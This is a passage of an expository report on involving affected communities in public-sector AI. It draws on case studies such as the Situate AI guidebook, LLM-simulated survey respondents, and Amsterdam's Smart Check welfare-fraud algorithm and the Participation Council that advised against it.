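At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan described moving from traditional participatory design to a form that shares decisions with a community from the start. Dillahunt had found that early involvement makes it much more likely that people will foresee harms and deal with them before anyone builds the technology.

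### Opening the early decisions

Some official guidance now tells staff to question the need for AI. The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* has them define the problem first and then check whether it needs AI. The Situate AI Guidebook makes that step a discussion, with questions for an agency to consider before going ahead with an AI tool. Kawakami and colleagues developed it over eight months with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each participant proposed questions, and later participants also reviewed the growing list.

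The result is a set of 132 questions, with 52 about goals and intended use, 38 about social and legal matters, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the agency would run the tool. One question is what new problems the tool would cause elsewhere if it worked perfectly.

The suggested process has four stages:

1. A facilitator picks the topics and invites people to a workshop.
2. The group works through selected questions, and the facilitator records disagreements and gaps in its knowledge.
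3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any work still to do.
4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for comments.

Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require consensus, but dropped the idea when participants told them it was impractical and unnecessary.

A clear weakness of the process is that the current version is for agency staff. Some workshops may include community members, but the wider public joins only at the fourth stage, when a recommendation already exists. One community advocate had warned of this pattern, in which "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". The advocates wanted to join the workshops, get paid for their time and hear how their input was used. Two frontline workers suggested that workers first meet separately and bring their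 concerns to the larger group in writing, because social workers might not speak up in front of their managers.

The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. The project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, still offers version 1 as a work in progress and has no results, so it is unclear whether these questions have ever led an agency to change or drop a proposal.

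Martin and colleagues propose a different method, *community-based system dynamics*, in which a community draws and tests its own account of how a problem works. People begin with a causal loop diagram, drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect and marking it with a plus if the two rise and fall together, or a minus if one rises as the other falls. In an example about lending, repayments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans and therefore more borrowers, who can then raise the score further by repaying or lower it by defaulting.

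The group can then turn the drawing into a model with quantities that build up or drain away over time. For the number of borrowers, the rule is:

borrowers next year = borrowers this year + new borrowers − borrowers who finish repaying − borrowers who default

A computer can simulate such rules to show what a policy might do over several years. For the city's tool, an applicant might add that people who wait months for a decision borrow from relatives, which makes their files look less urgent and keeps them waiting longer. The city would have trouble finding that loop in its records.

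The aim is for communities to learn to use the method themselves rather than just supply information to experts. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), a companion paper, adds that stakeholders should also learn to negotiate what fairness means in their own setting. Researchers have used the method on problems such as maternal health, food supply and alcohol abuse. Martin and colleagues propose it for AI but do not test it on an AI project, so its record elsewhere is the main reason to expect it to work.

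A study in Los Angeles County came closer to an actual product. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) asked residents about a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. No model existed yet. Participants saw eight mock-up screens, which included a made-up score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10 points.

Thirty residents completed a survey. Seven completed it during a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025, which included about 32 minutes of discussion, and the other 23 completed it after watching a recording. The researchers had particularly encouraged people from Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to take part, because fires had devastated those areas in January 2025. Three participants lived in Pasadena and none in the other two areas, and 83% of the sample had never experienced a wildfire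 evacuation or property damage. The study therefore gathered very little input from the people with the most relevant experience.

Two-thirds said they would be likely to use the app. Of the 28 who answered a question about their concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, and one person feared that the app's makers would sell the data to insurers. Cost was the most common obstacle to acting on the app's advice. At the town hall, people named risks that the app might miss, such as wind, eucalyptus trees and badly kept neighbouring properties.

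The researchers then grouped related survey answers and comments under nine values, such as privacy and fairness across neighbourhoods. In a table they call the AI Value Map, they listed the evidence for each value, one or more design requirements, and what might go wrong if the developers ignored them. The privacy concerns led to a requirement that the app explain how it will use and store a photo before anyone uploads it, and let people delete it afterwards. The fear about insurers led to a rule that the app share nothing with third parties unless the resident separately agrees. Because renters and flat owners often can't alter a building, the app must tailor its advice to what each person has the authority to change.

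This makes it possible to trace a requirement back to what people said, which is rare in such projects. But the researchers wrote the requirements themselves, so the requirements can miss part of what people said. When residents pointed out that a photograph might not capture wind, the researchers wrote a requirement to provide current local risk information and make clear that the photo-based score excludes such changing conditions. This discloses the limitation, but residents who wanted the score to account for wind might not consider their concern addressed.

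The scope was also narrower than the early timing suggests. Residents were early enough to influence the app's data rules and its advice, but the researchers had already settled on a phone app that scores homes from photographs. None of the survey's 31 questions asked whether anyone should build it.

Nobody yet knows whether the developers will follow the requirements. Hosseini and colleagues call them provisional and plan to build a working prototype next. Because they wrote the map before any model existed, outsiders can compare it with the finished app to see which requirements the developers kept.

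## Who takes part, and who chooses them?

The wildfire app study in Los Angeles County consulted residents before any model existed, but few of them had fled a wildfire or lost property to one. Early consultation has limited use if the wrong people come. A project might choose people because the system affects them, because together they represent a population, or because they know something the developers don't. Each reason calls for a different way of recruiting, and each way tends to miss different people.

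If the city wants to hear from people its benefit tool will affect, it needs to recruit benefit applicants. Organisers usually find them through a community partner they already know and trust, such as a tenants' association or a food bank. But the partner may become a gatekeeper, because it will introduce the people it knows, who may be its most active members, and it has aims of its own. An applicant who belongs to no organisation will probably never hear about the workshops.

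If the city wants a panel that represents its residents, it should select people at random, which also stops officials from inviting their friends. But random selection can leave out a small group that the decision affects most. Suppose one resident in 20 applies for housing benefit. A random panel of 40 would contain two applicants on average, but there is about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it would contain none. The city can fix this by selecting extra applicants.

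Refusals are harder to fix. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey of randomly selected American adults in which 86% of the panel members sampled responded. The response rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. The margin of error, 1.8 percentage points, accounts for chance in sampling but not for any differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

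If the city wants particular knowledge, it can pick people for what they know, which is called purposive recruitment. It might invite a caseworker who has handled thousands of files and an applicant whose last claim went wrong. This finds faults efficiently, but the recruiter has to guess in advance whose knowledge matters. In 47 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues surveyed, project leads relied on assumptions about people's backgrounds and recruited whoever was convenient or came forward, an approach one interviewee described as "just talk to some of your friends".

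The city could also draw names at random from its list of past applicants. This would keep the partner from choosing who takes part, but it would still miss everyone who gave up on the application form.

### Who does the recruiting

The study by Kim and colleagues is mainly about recruitment. The 37 projects it covers mostly recruited either a system's users or the people who supplied and labelled its data. Caseworkers use the city's tool, which makes decisions about applicants. Some teams deliberately left out people in the applicants' position. One team building a tool for healthcare workers excluded patients, who were harder to engage and had a less direct relationship with the system.

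Researchers usually recruited the participants, most often through organisations such as advocacy groups and charities. In a few projects, a community approached the researchers or developed the research problem with them.

Several papers gave too little detail for Kim and colleagues to tell who had recruited participants or how. Some named only the type of organisation involved, which may protect people's privacy. Papers also didn't consistently explain why a team had excluded a group or which personal contacts had helped, and they tended to leave out failed attempts and refusals. Without a record of refusals, readers can't tell from a list of participants whether everyone accepted or most people refused.

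Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks to find partners. Approaching strangers had mixed results. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local charities without starting any collaborations. An interviewee from a non-profit contacted strangers anyway, because familiar partners tended to have the same interests. The same interviewee said that a university's past treatment of a community can make people in that community reluctant to trust the university's researchers.

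Kim and colleagues conclude that how much power participants get depends more on their relationship with the researchers than on how they were recruited. Crowdsourcing, for example, usually gives contributors little say, but one worker-led campaign used it to collect data on how algorithms set workers' pay. In another project, a charity's chief executive was enthusiastic at first, but the collaboration broke down just before deployment. The researcher thought that inviting the charity to far more meetings, including technical ones, might have saved it.

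That conclusion is plausible, but the authors interviewed only five researchers, all of whom they already knew, and no community groups. Good relationships also didn't guarantee that the systems would last. Three of the five researchers said that charities had stopped using the algorithms built for them, in some cases because the charity had changed how it collected data.

Companies have trouble with recruitment too. Kallina and Singh (2024) interviewed AI practitioners in companies and other organisations. Kim and colleagues report that 70% of these practitioners said their samples were not inclusive. The practitioners found some groups hard to identify or contact, and thought those groups had little incentive to take part.

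### Pay, time and access

An applicant with two jobs may have to miss a shift to attend a workshop. Pay can cover the lost wages, but it doesn't help someone who can't leave a child alone or follow the discussion in English. The city would need to offer childcare, interpreters and a choice of times, and let people take part by phone. It should also make sure the payment doesn't reduce anyone's benefits.

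Partners also need money. An interviewee told Kim and colleagues that projects should pay the community organisation and its staff for coordination, as well as paying the participants. If a partner has no capacity to spare, asking it to help adds to its burden. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, want governments to simplify infrastructure funding for partners who don't know the government's systems, and funders to judge research proposals on whether communities lead the work.

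A project's schedule can exclude people. Academics told Delgado and colleagues that semester-long projects and pressure to publish left little time to build relationships. A researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues left out a group because the extra work, such as getting ethics approval, could have added years. The researcher regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Such a sample is better than none if the aim is to discover problems, since one participant can reveal a fault that nobody else has noticed, but it would be wrong to treat that participant's preferences as the group's.

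### Affected but not invited

Companies often know their systems affect people they haven't consulted. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly asking about one specific system each had worked on. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who don't use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%.

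Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. The test could easily have missed a modest difference, because 4% of 130 is only about five people. The sample is also imperfect, because 99 respondents came from a paid research panel that had no filter for AI practitioners. The survey itself screened for AI experience, however.

Who chooses the participants may explain part of the gap. When asked who decides the scope of involvement, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. Practitioners involved typical end users more often than any other outside group (58%), and these users' satisfaction also affects sales.

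Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who contribute to an AI system without having any formal relationship with it. For the city's tool, these would include past applicants whose files train the model, while current applicants would be primary stakeholders because the tool acts on them directly.

The researchers interviewed 12 people who were researchers, developers, activists or data workers. They propose a ladder with three rungs, each of which depends on the one below:

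1. *Informedness*: people know and understand enough to decide whether to take part.
2. *Consent*: they can agree or refuse without coercion.
3. *Agency*: they can shape both their own participation and what comes of it.

The first of the study's three groups is the *reluctant data contributors*, who would withdraw their data if they could. One is a volunteer moderator on a website whose content trains language models. She knows this, but can only accept it or leave her community. Another took a paid job checking online content, which the company described as "slightly challenging". She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country, so her earlier consent no longer covered the work. By contrast, a mental health expert who labels therapy sessions had some agency, because she could swap any session she found too distressing and still keep her job.

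*Activists* try to win agency for themselves and others. One used to label data online but stopped when she was given photographs of border crossings to tag and realised that the client might use her work for something she opposed. She now campaigns for data workers' rights, including shorter consent forms, because workers who lose money by reading long ones just click "okay". Campaigning takes time and energy, and the activists wanted more support from researchers and designers.

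*Well-intentioned practitioners* can give agency to people they meet. One practitioner who builds farming tools asked farmers what they needed, gave them a model to try and changed it in response. But practitioners can't do this for everyone whose writing is in a public dataset. One practitioner writes articles to inform these people but can't tell whether they read them.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they do show where people lack agency. The order of the ladder's rungs suits data contributors better than benefit applicants, because someone who needs help with the rent can't freely refuse the city's tool and so could never reach agency. But agency can come from a group's authority as well as from personal consent. A tenants' panel with a veto would give applicants power over the tool even if no individual could opt out.

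### People who stand in for others

When a project can't reach the people it needs, it may use a proxy, a person or model that stands in for them. Delgado and colleagues found human proxies both in the papers they surveyed and in their interviews. In one education project, teachers played the part of children to help design a robot's behaviour. A technology company asked employees to speak for their own demographic groups. Another team relied on policymakers to summarise what the people affected were saying.

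Project teams have decent reasons to use proxies. Affected people have limited time, and teams have limited money. An interviewee working on social welfare said that children had no say in the project because the law didn't consider them capable of making decisions. Using proxies can also be safer. Researchers working on a health counselling chatbot hired actors to play patients, which can spare patients from reliving painful conversations. Some proxies also know things that no single participant could. A teacher who has watched hundreds of children use software can describe mistakes that many of them make.

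But a teacher sees children only in some settings, and children may hide things from teachers. Employees are an even weaker substitute. Someone at a technology company may share an applicant's ethnicity but have a good salary and know a lot about software. Delgado and colleagues warn that choosing such people can exclude the more marginalised members of a group, and that members of any group differ in their needs and preferences. They consider proxies especially risky for questions about values or fairness.

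It is therefore safer to ask proxies what they have observed than what other people want. A caseworker can tell the city how often applicants misread a letter, but the city should ask the applicants themselves whether they would accept a longer wait in return for fewer mistakes.

User researchers can also act as intermediaries between participants and developers. They often choose the participants, run the sessions and report the results. The argument for this is that they can explain technical choices in plain language and restrain developers who expect too much of the technology. But they also decide which comments reach the developers, and may give some participants' views more weight while leaving out others. One interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all"; colleagues who specialised in user research did most of the talking. Having developers sit in on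 the sessions would reduce this problem with little extra effort.

### Simulated participants

Some projects train a model on a real person's choices and let it vote for them. Others simulate participants without involving a real person, by giving a language model a description, such as "a 34-year-old renter with two children", and asking it to answer as such a person would. Researchers call the results silicon samples, synthetic users or digital twins. They cost very little and are ready in minutes.

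*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes an encouraging early result. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of real survey respondents, and its answers closely matched the overall pattern of human answers. Sun and colleagues later found that models did worst on socially sensitive topics, where they leaned towards socially acceptable answers. A housing benefit survey would cover many such topics, including whether someone has hidden a debt.

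A good overall match can also conceal large errors about particular groups. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey firm Verasight turned the traits of 1,500 real respondents into written descriptions and had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, predict their answers to three questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the overall error in this first study at about 4 percentage points for Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly. Within subgroups, the average error was over 10 points. On new or less polarised questions, even the model's overall predictions were poor.

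*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), also found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Black adults and Republicans. Verasight and Pew both survey real people, so they have a stake in this result, but academics have found similar problems.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models' answers with real people's answers to ten questions from a survey of American attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. As a baseline, they used a table of the most common answer among real people with each combination of demographic traits. On the American questions, the best language model only matched the table. On the international ones, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

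The researchers also measured stereotyping. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in people's answers their group explains:

share explained = variation between groups ÷ total variation

The share of variation explained runs from 0%, where knowing someone's group doesn't help you predict their answer, to 100%, where you can predict it exactly. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers.

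Such errors could change decisions. Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group to target. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and the resulting choice was wrong in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. None of the four models is among today's strongest, and the researchers tested only descriptions based on demographic traits, so newer models or richer descriptions might do better.

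Simulations can make members of a group too similar to one another, which critics often call flattening, and also too different from everyone else. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In the city's case, simulated single parents might all want the same thing from the tool. The simulation would then leave out the few with an unusual problem, who may be the people the city most needs to hear from.

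The city also couldn't easily tell when the simulation was wrong. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) offers two measures that can flag distorted answers, but only for the questions its researchers evaluated. To check answers about a new threshold, the city would have to ask real applicants, which it had hoped to avoid.

Even a perfectly accurate simulation wouldn't give applicants any power, because a simulated applicant can't refuse to take part, complain to a councillor or hold the city to a promise. Pew Research Center similarly says that part of the purpose of polling is to ask real people, however well AI learns to imitate them. Simulations are more useful for preparing research. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work in which models helped generate hypotheses even though their preferences differed from people's. The city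 could use a simulation to look for confusing questions in a draft survey before sending it to applicants.

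## What changes when people are consulted on a system others have planned?

Unlike a simulated applicant, a real one can object to a plan, but usually sees it only after someone else has written it. In both of the lighter modes of participation, people respond to the project owner's plan, either by commenting on it ("consult") or by weighing options within it ("include"), and the owner decides. The tactics differ in who writes the question and what the owner must do with the answer.

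In a survey, the city writes the questions and usually the possible answers, so applicants have little room to raise anything else. Interviews also start from the city's questions, but applicants can raise other issues and a good interviewer will follow them up. In a comment period, the city publishes a draft and anyone can comment on any part of it. This gives people more freedom, but it favours those with time to read a technical document and comes when the draft is nearly finished.

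An advisory panel is a standing group that the owner consults repeatedly, so its members can learn how the system works. Many panels are also allowed to give advice that nobody requested. Groningen's ethics committee on data and technology has that right, but an alderman chose the subject of its first advice. *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in bij het handhaven* (Ethische commissie van de gemeente Groningen, 2023) covers how the city uses shared data to check benefit claims. Panels need not include anyone the system affects. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, or algorithm advisory council, consisted of four academic experts.

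Citizens' juries are the main tactic for the include mode. A few dozen people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence over several days, discuss the options and make recommendations. Larger versions are called citizens' assemblies. Both come from deliberative democracy, which *Participatory AI* describes as mainly concerned with legitimacy, meaning which procedures can justify a decision made on the public's behalf.

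| Tactic | Who writes the question | What the owner gets | What the owner must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | The owner, usually with the possible answers | Totals and percentages | Nothing |
| Interviews | The owner, though people can depart from it | The interviewer's summary | Nothing |
| Comment period | The owner writes a draft and people choose what to comment on | Written comments | Sometimes publish a reply |
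| Advisory panel | The owner, and often the panel too | Formal advice | Whatever the panel's founding rules require |
| Citizens' jury | The sponsor | Recommendations with reasons | Whatever the sponsor promised |

Often nobody uses any of these tactics. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), researchers interviewed people who work on public-sector algorithms and found citizens "structurally absent" throughout an algorithm's life cycle. Most interviewees didn't mention citizens.

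### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people its algorithm would affect. The project is unusually well documented because the city gave reporters the model and its paperwork. The city published its own account on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project jointly, and their main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

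When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. In more than half of cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would do the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more applications with real errors.

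People in the Netherlands had good reason to be nervous about this. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The city also consulted the Participation Council, which advised on welfare policy and was separate from the elected city council. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. In late 2021 the project team explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis results to the Participation Council and answered questions, and two more meetings followed.

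In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Its members thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city followed some of this advice. It reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age, but it continued with the project.

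In a May 2022 test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team then changed how much each past case counted in training, which removed most of that gap, and tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that the bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men.

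The two sides disagree about how well the pilot went otherwise. The city says the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. It also reports that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly, and neither side's conclusion about performance is very secure.

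In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate advising the city, recommended that it end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. Some team members had wanted about another year to improve the model.

The elected council then reviewed the decision. The city's account dates the first committee meeting on the final evaluation to February 2023, but the pilot had not started by then, so the year must be 2024. After a technical session in March, councillors agreed on 17 April to end the project. The account gives no year for that vote, but it must also be 2024, because the vote came after the alderman's decision and before Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) appeared that July.

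By then the Participation Council no longer existed. The city's executive proposed abolishing it in December 2023, and the elected council agreed on 24 January 2024. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The timing is poor evidence of retaliation. But the abolition left the people who had advised against the project with no official body to speak through when politicians finally examined the results.

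### Did the Participation Council make a difference?

The city concludes that participation played a "crucial role". It credits the Participation Council with identifying variables that could lead to discrimination, and notes that the concerns that ended the project were similar to the council's. The reporters emphasise that the city went ahead despite the council's objections. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, because judging the council's effect requires asking what would have happened without it.

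Without the Participation Council, the city would probably have kept age in the model for longer. The city had already done a bias analysis when it presented the model, but the council still found year of birth among the variables. The city might have removed it later anyway, since it wanted to avoid sensitive characteristics, but both accounts credit the council with the change.

That change seems to have done little for the applicants the council was worried about. A model can discriminate by nationality without data on nationality if its other inputs differ between groups. None of Smart Check's 15 variables referred explicitly to gender or racial background, yet it was biased in both the early test and the pilot.

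The project would probably have ended even without the advice from March 2022. The team knew that the city would cancel it if they couldn't fix the bias, and the pilot showed that they hadn't. De Zwart had recommended stopping for his own reasons. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

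The similarity in concerns that the city cites is weak evidence that the Participation Council influenced the final decision, for the same reason that a match between a citizens' panel's ideas and a government's policy is weak evidence of the panel's influence. The council's advice may have led the city to make preventing discrimination a condition of going ahead, but this is unproven without a dated record of who set that condition and why.

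If the city had followed the advice in 2022, it would not have experimented on those 1,600 applicants and would have saved some of the roughly €535,000 it estimates it spent. The applicants would still have been screened by caseworkers, who were also biased and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the group had always said the existing system was discriminatory. Its members wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork recipients face and officials' distrust of recipients.

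Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right, but a panel can be useful without approving a project. The data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte had all approved Smart Check, while the Participation Council warned of the problem that later caused it to fail.

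It could do so partly because it wrote its own formal advice on the use of the algorithm, rather than answering set questions. If the city had instead surveyed benefit recipients about which variables seemed fair, it might well have removed age and truthfully reported that it had acted on their answers, but it would not have received formal advice to stop.

### A choice that a jury could have made

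Smart Check also involved a decision that would have suited a citizens' jury, which was what "fair" should mean. Officials considered several definitions, including these two:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

false discovery rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged in the group

In figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model, these definitions gave opposite answers:

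| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first definition, because it wrongly flagged more of them, and unfair to Dutch applicants by the second, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be wrong. Making the model fairer by one definition tends to make it less fair by another when groups differ in how many of their applications need investigating. The city's officials chose to equalise the false positive share because they thought needless investigations harm people and every group should bear that burden equally.

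That is a reasonable argument, but it is about values, and lay people could have judged it. A jury could have seen both sets of figures, heard from someone who had been needlessly investigated, and recommended a definition. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, told the reporters that questions such as "What is bias?" are political and can't be reduced to a checkbox.

A jury asked to choose between definitions of fairness has no obvious way to say that the city shouldn't build the model. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues that even in a well-designed process, participants struggle to reach that conclusion when a project is funded and scheduled on the assumption that it will deliver a technical solution. In a Danish study of job placement services, for example, data scientists had assumed that they would build a tool to profile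 individuals, but caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the service was organised. Sponsors can give participants a way to reject a project by adding "none of these" to the options and promising in advance to take that answer seriously.

Amsterdam residents deliberated about AI around the time the Smart Check pilot ended, though not about Smart Check. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes a project with the city that combined an online survey, which 331 people completed, with workshops for 30 people in September 2023. The workshops were for groups that such exercises often miss, mainly elderly residents and representatives of youth organisations, so they were closer to a public panel than to a jury chosen by lot.

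Participants used cards to work out when three city systems would be acceptable: air quality monitoring, digital identity on public transport and video surveillance. For each system they considered what data it would collect, who would benefit, what people should get in return and what safeguards it needed. The organisers chose the systems and the categories, but participants could and did reject uses altogether.

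In the survey, 94% to 96% of respondents accepted air quality sensors in public spaces, while most rejected facial recognition in residential areas. Workshop participants ruled out sensors in private or semi-private spaces whatever the benefits, and considered any use of biometric data unjustifiable in the systems they discussed. The project's "red lines" also included predictive systems for law enforcement. It isn't clear whether that red line covered Smart Check, which screened benefit applications, but the worry about biased predictions was similar.

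Fontes and Jansen describe linking such input to policy as a persistent challenge. The design of the sessions probably made this harder, because they covered kinds of technology rather than a particular system awaiting approval. People could say what they would and would not accept, but no official had to make a decision afterwards.

### Which advice do authorities take?

The clearest evidence on what happens to citizens' proposals comes from outside AI. Font and colleagues followed proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found that authorities pick the ones that suit them. Authorities were less likely to adopt proposals that were expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the municipality. The Brussels transport panel fits this pattern, since most of the ideas the government adopted in full were close to what it already planned.

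Smart Check also fits this pattern. Removing a few variables took little effort and let the team continue, whereas stopping would have meant abandoning more than two years of work.

Other Dutch welfare panels have had similar experiences. National law requires municipalities to let benefit recipients advise on welfare policy, and most do this through a clients' council. Nationale ombudsman's *Inspraak mag geen vinkje zijn!* ("Participation must not be a box to tick!", 2023) draws on conversations with eleven such councils and similar bodies. Councils often named more readable official letters among their important successes. Those that were happy with their influence had joined the process early, while the unhappy ones often saw a proposal only after officials had put a lot of work into it and it had gone through the municipality's internal approvals.

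People involved in these panels tend to think they work. For *Cliëntenparticipatie*, a study for the Dutch social affairs ministry, Schaap, Otto and colleagues (2023) surveyed municipal policy advisers and clients' councils. Three-quarters of the advisers and 83% of the councils agreed that client participation makes policy fit people's needs better. Fewer agreed that it makes policy more effective (53% of advisers and 66% of councils), and 45% of advisers were neutral. The survey collected opinions from people who run or sit on the panels, so it can't show how often advice changed a decision, and only about 60 advisers answered. One of the main complaints in the study's interviews and survey was that clients' input had limited effect.

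Consultation on an AI project is most likely to lead to easy changes that leave the plan intact, such as rewording a letter, fixing a confusing screen or removing a variable that can't be justified. These changes can matter a good deal to an applicant who would otherwise misread the letter and miss a deadline. Consultation seldom stops a project or changes its purpose, and when a project does stop after people object, something else has often gone wrong as well.

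### What makes advice harder to ignore?

A duty to respond is the simplest remedy. The ombudsman recommends that municipalities always explain why they do or don't follow a council's advice. Schaap and colleagues use a Dutch version of the participation ladder that separates consulting people from taking their advice. An organisation consults people when it only asks for their feedback, and takes their advice when it has to give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The 2023 grid puts both under "consult".

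Amsterdam's rules for the Participation Council's successor don't go this far. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the six to twelve members of a new Advisory Council. The executive must give the council adequate information in good time and expressly weigh any advice that arrives by the deadline, normally six weeks, but it doesn't have to reply with reasons. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which the city explains as a limit on terms of office, so nobody who served on it during Smart Check can bring that experience to the new council.

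The new rules would not have stopped Smart Check, because the executive could have weighed the advice and carried on. A duty to give reasons wouldn't have stopped it either, but it would have required the city to explain in 2022 why the expected benefits justified the risk of discrimination. De Zwart concluded in 2023 that the city had never sufficiently shown that they did.

Publication helps only if outsiders can learn from it. Amsterdam listed Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms in the spring of 2023, a year after the advice to stop. The entry, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, now marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and greater accuracy among the system's advantages. It omits the pilot's results and the Participation Council's objections. The reporters learned far more by requesting the model and the city's internal documents.

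*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports a similar problem with another Dutch system. Ombudsmen and civil society groups found its register entry so abstract that it raised more questions than it answered. The researchers warn that merely declaring that a risk assessment exists may give the public a false sense of security. They also found that the municipality lacked the capacity to involve citizens and outside groups, and caution critics against assuming bad faith. A duty to publish or reply will therefore achieve little if nobody has time to do it properly.

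An elected body can give advice political force if it hears the advice in time. Amsterdam's city council learned about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and IJmker felt that councillors were "being informed" and not asked. Once they got involved, two parties requested a technical session on the model and its results, and the alderman had to defend his decision in public. If the Participation Council's advice had gone straight to councillors in March 2022, they would have had a year to question the project before the model was used on a real application.

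Some elected bodies have a more permanent link to citizens. The Paris city council has a standing citizens' assembly that can propose legislation and monitor the city's policies. *Participatory AI* suggests the assembly could also monitor the city's use of AI.

Without such rules, a panel's influence depends heavily on who is in office. The councils that spoke to the ombudsman usually said their relations with the municipality changed significantly when a new alderman arrived. Some also relied on a helpful contact in the administration who passed on their advice and chased replies. Either person can leave, so a panel advising on the housing benefit tool should ask for three things in writing before its first meeting: early access to the plans, a reasoned reply by a fixed date, and the right to send its advice directly to the elected council.

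## Can people's preferences be turned into a rule for the system?

A panel's advice affects a system only if an official acts on it. Another tactic puts people's preferences into the software, so that they count in every decision it makes. A preference model learns from one person's choices and predicts how that person would vote on new cases. Computer scientists call this tactic "virtual democracy", and *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists attempts to apply it to self-driving cars, kidney exchanges and food donations.

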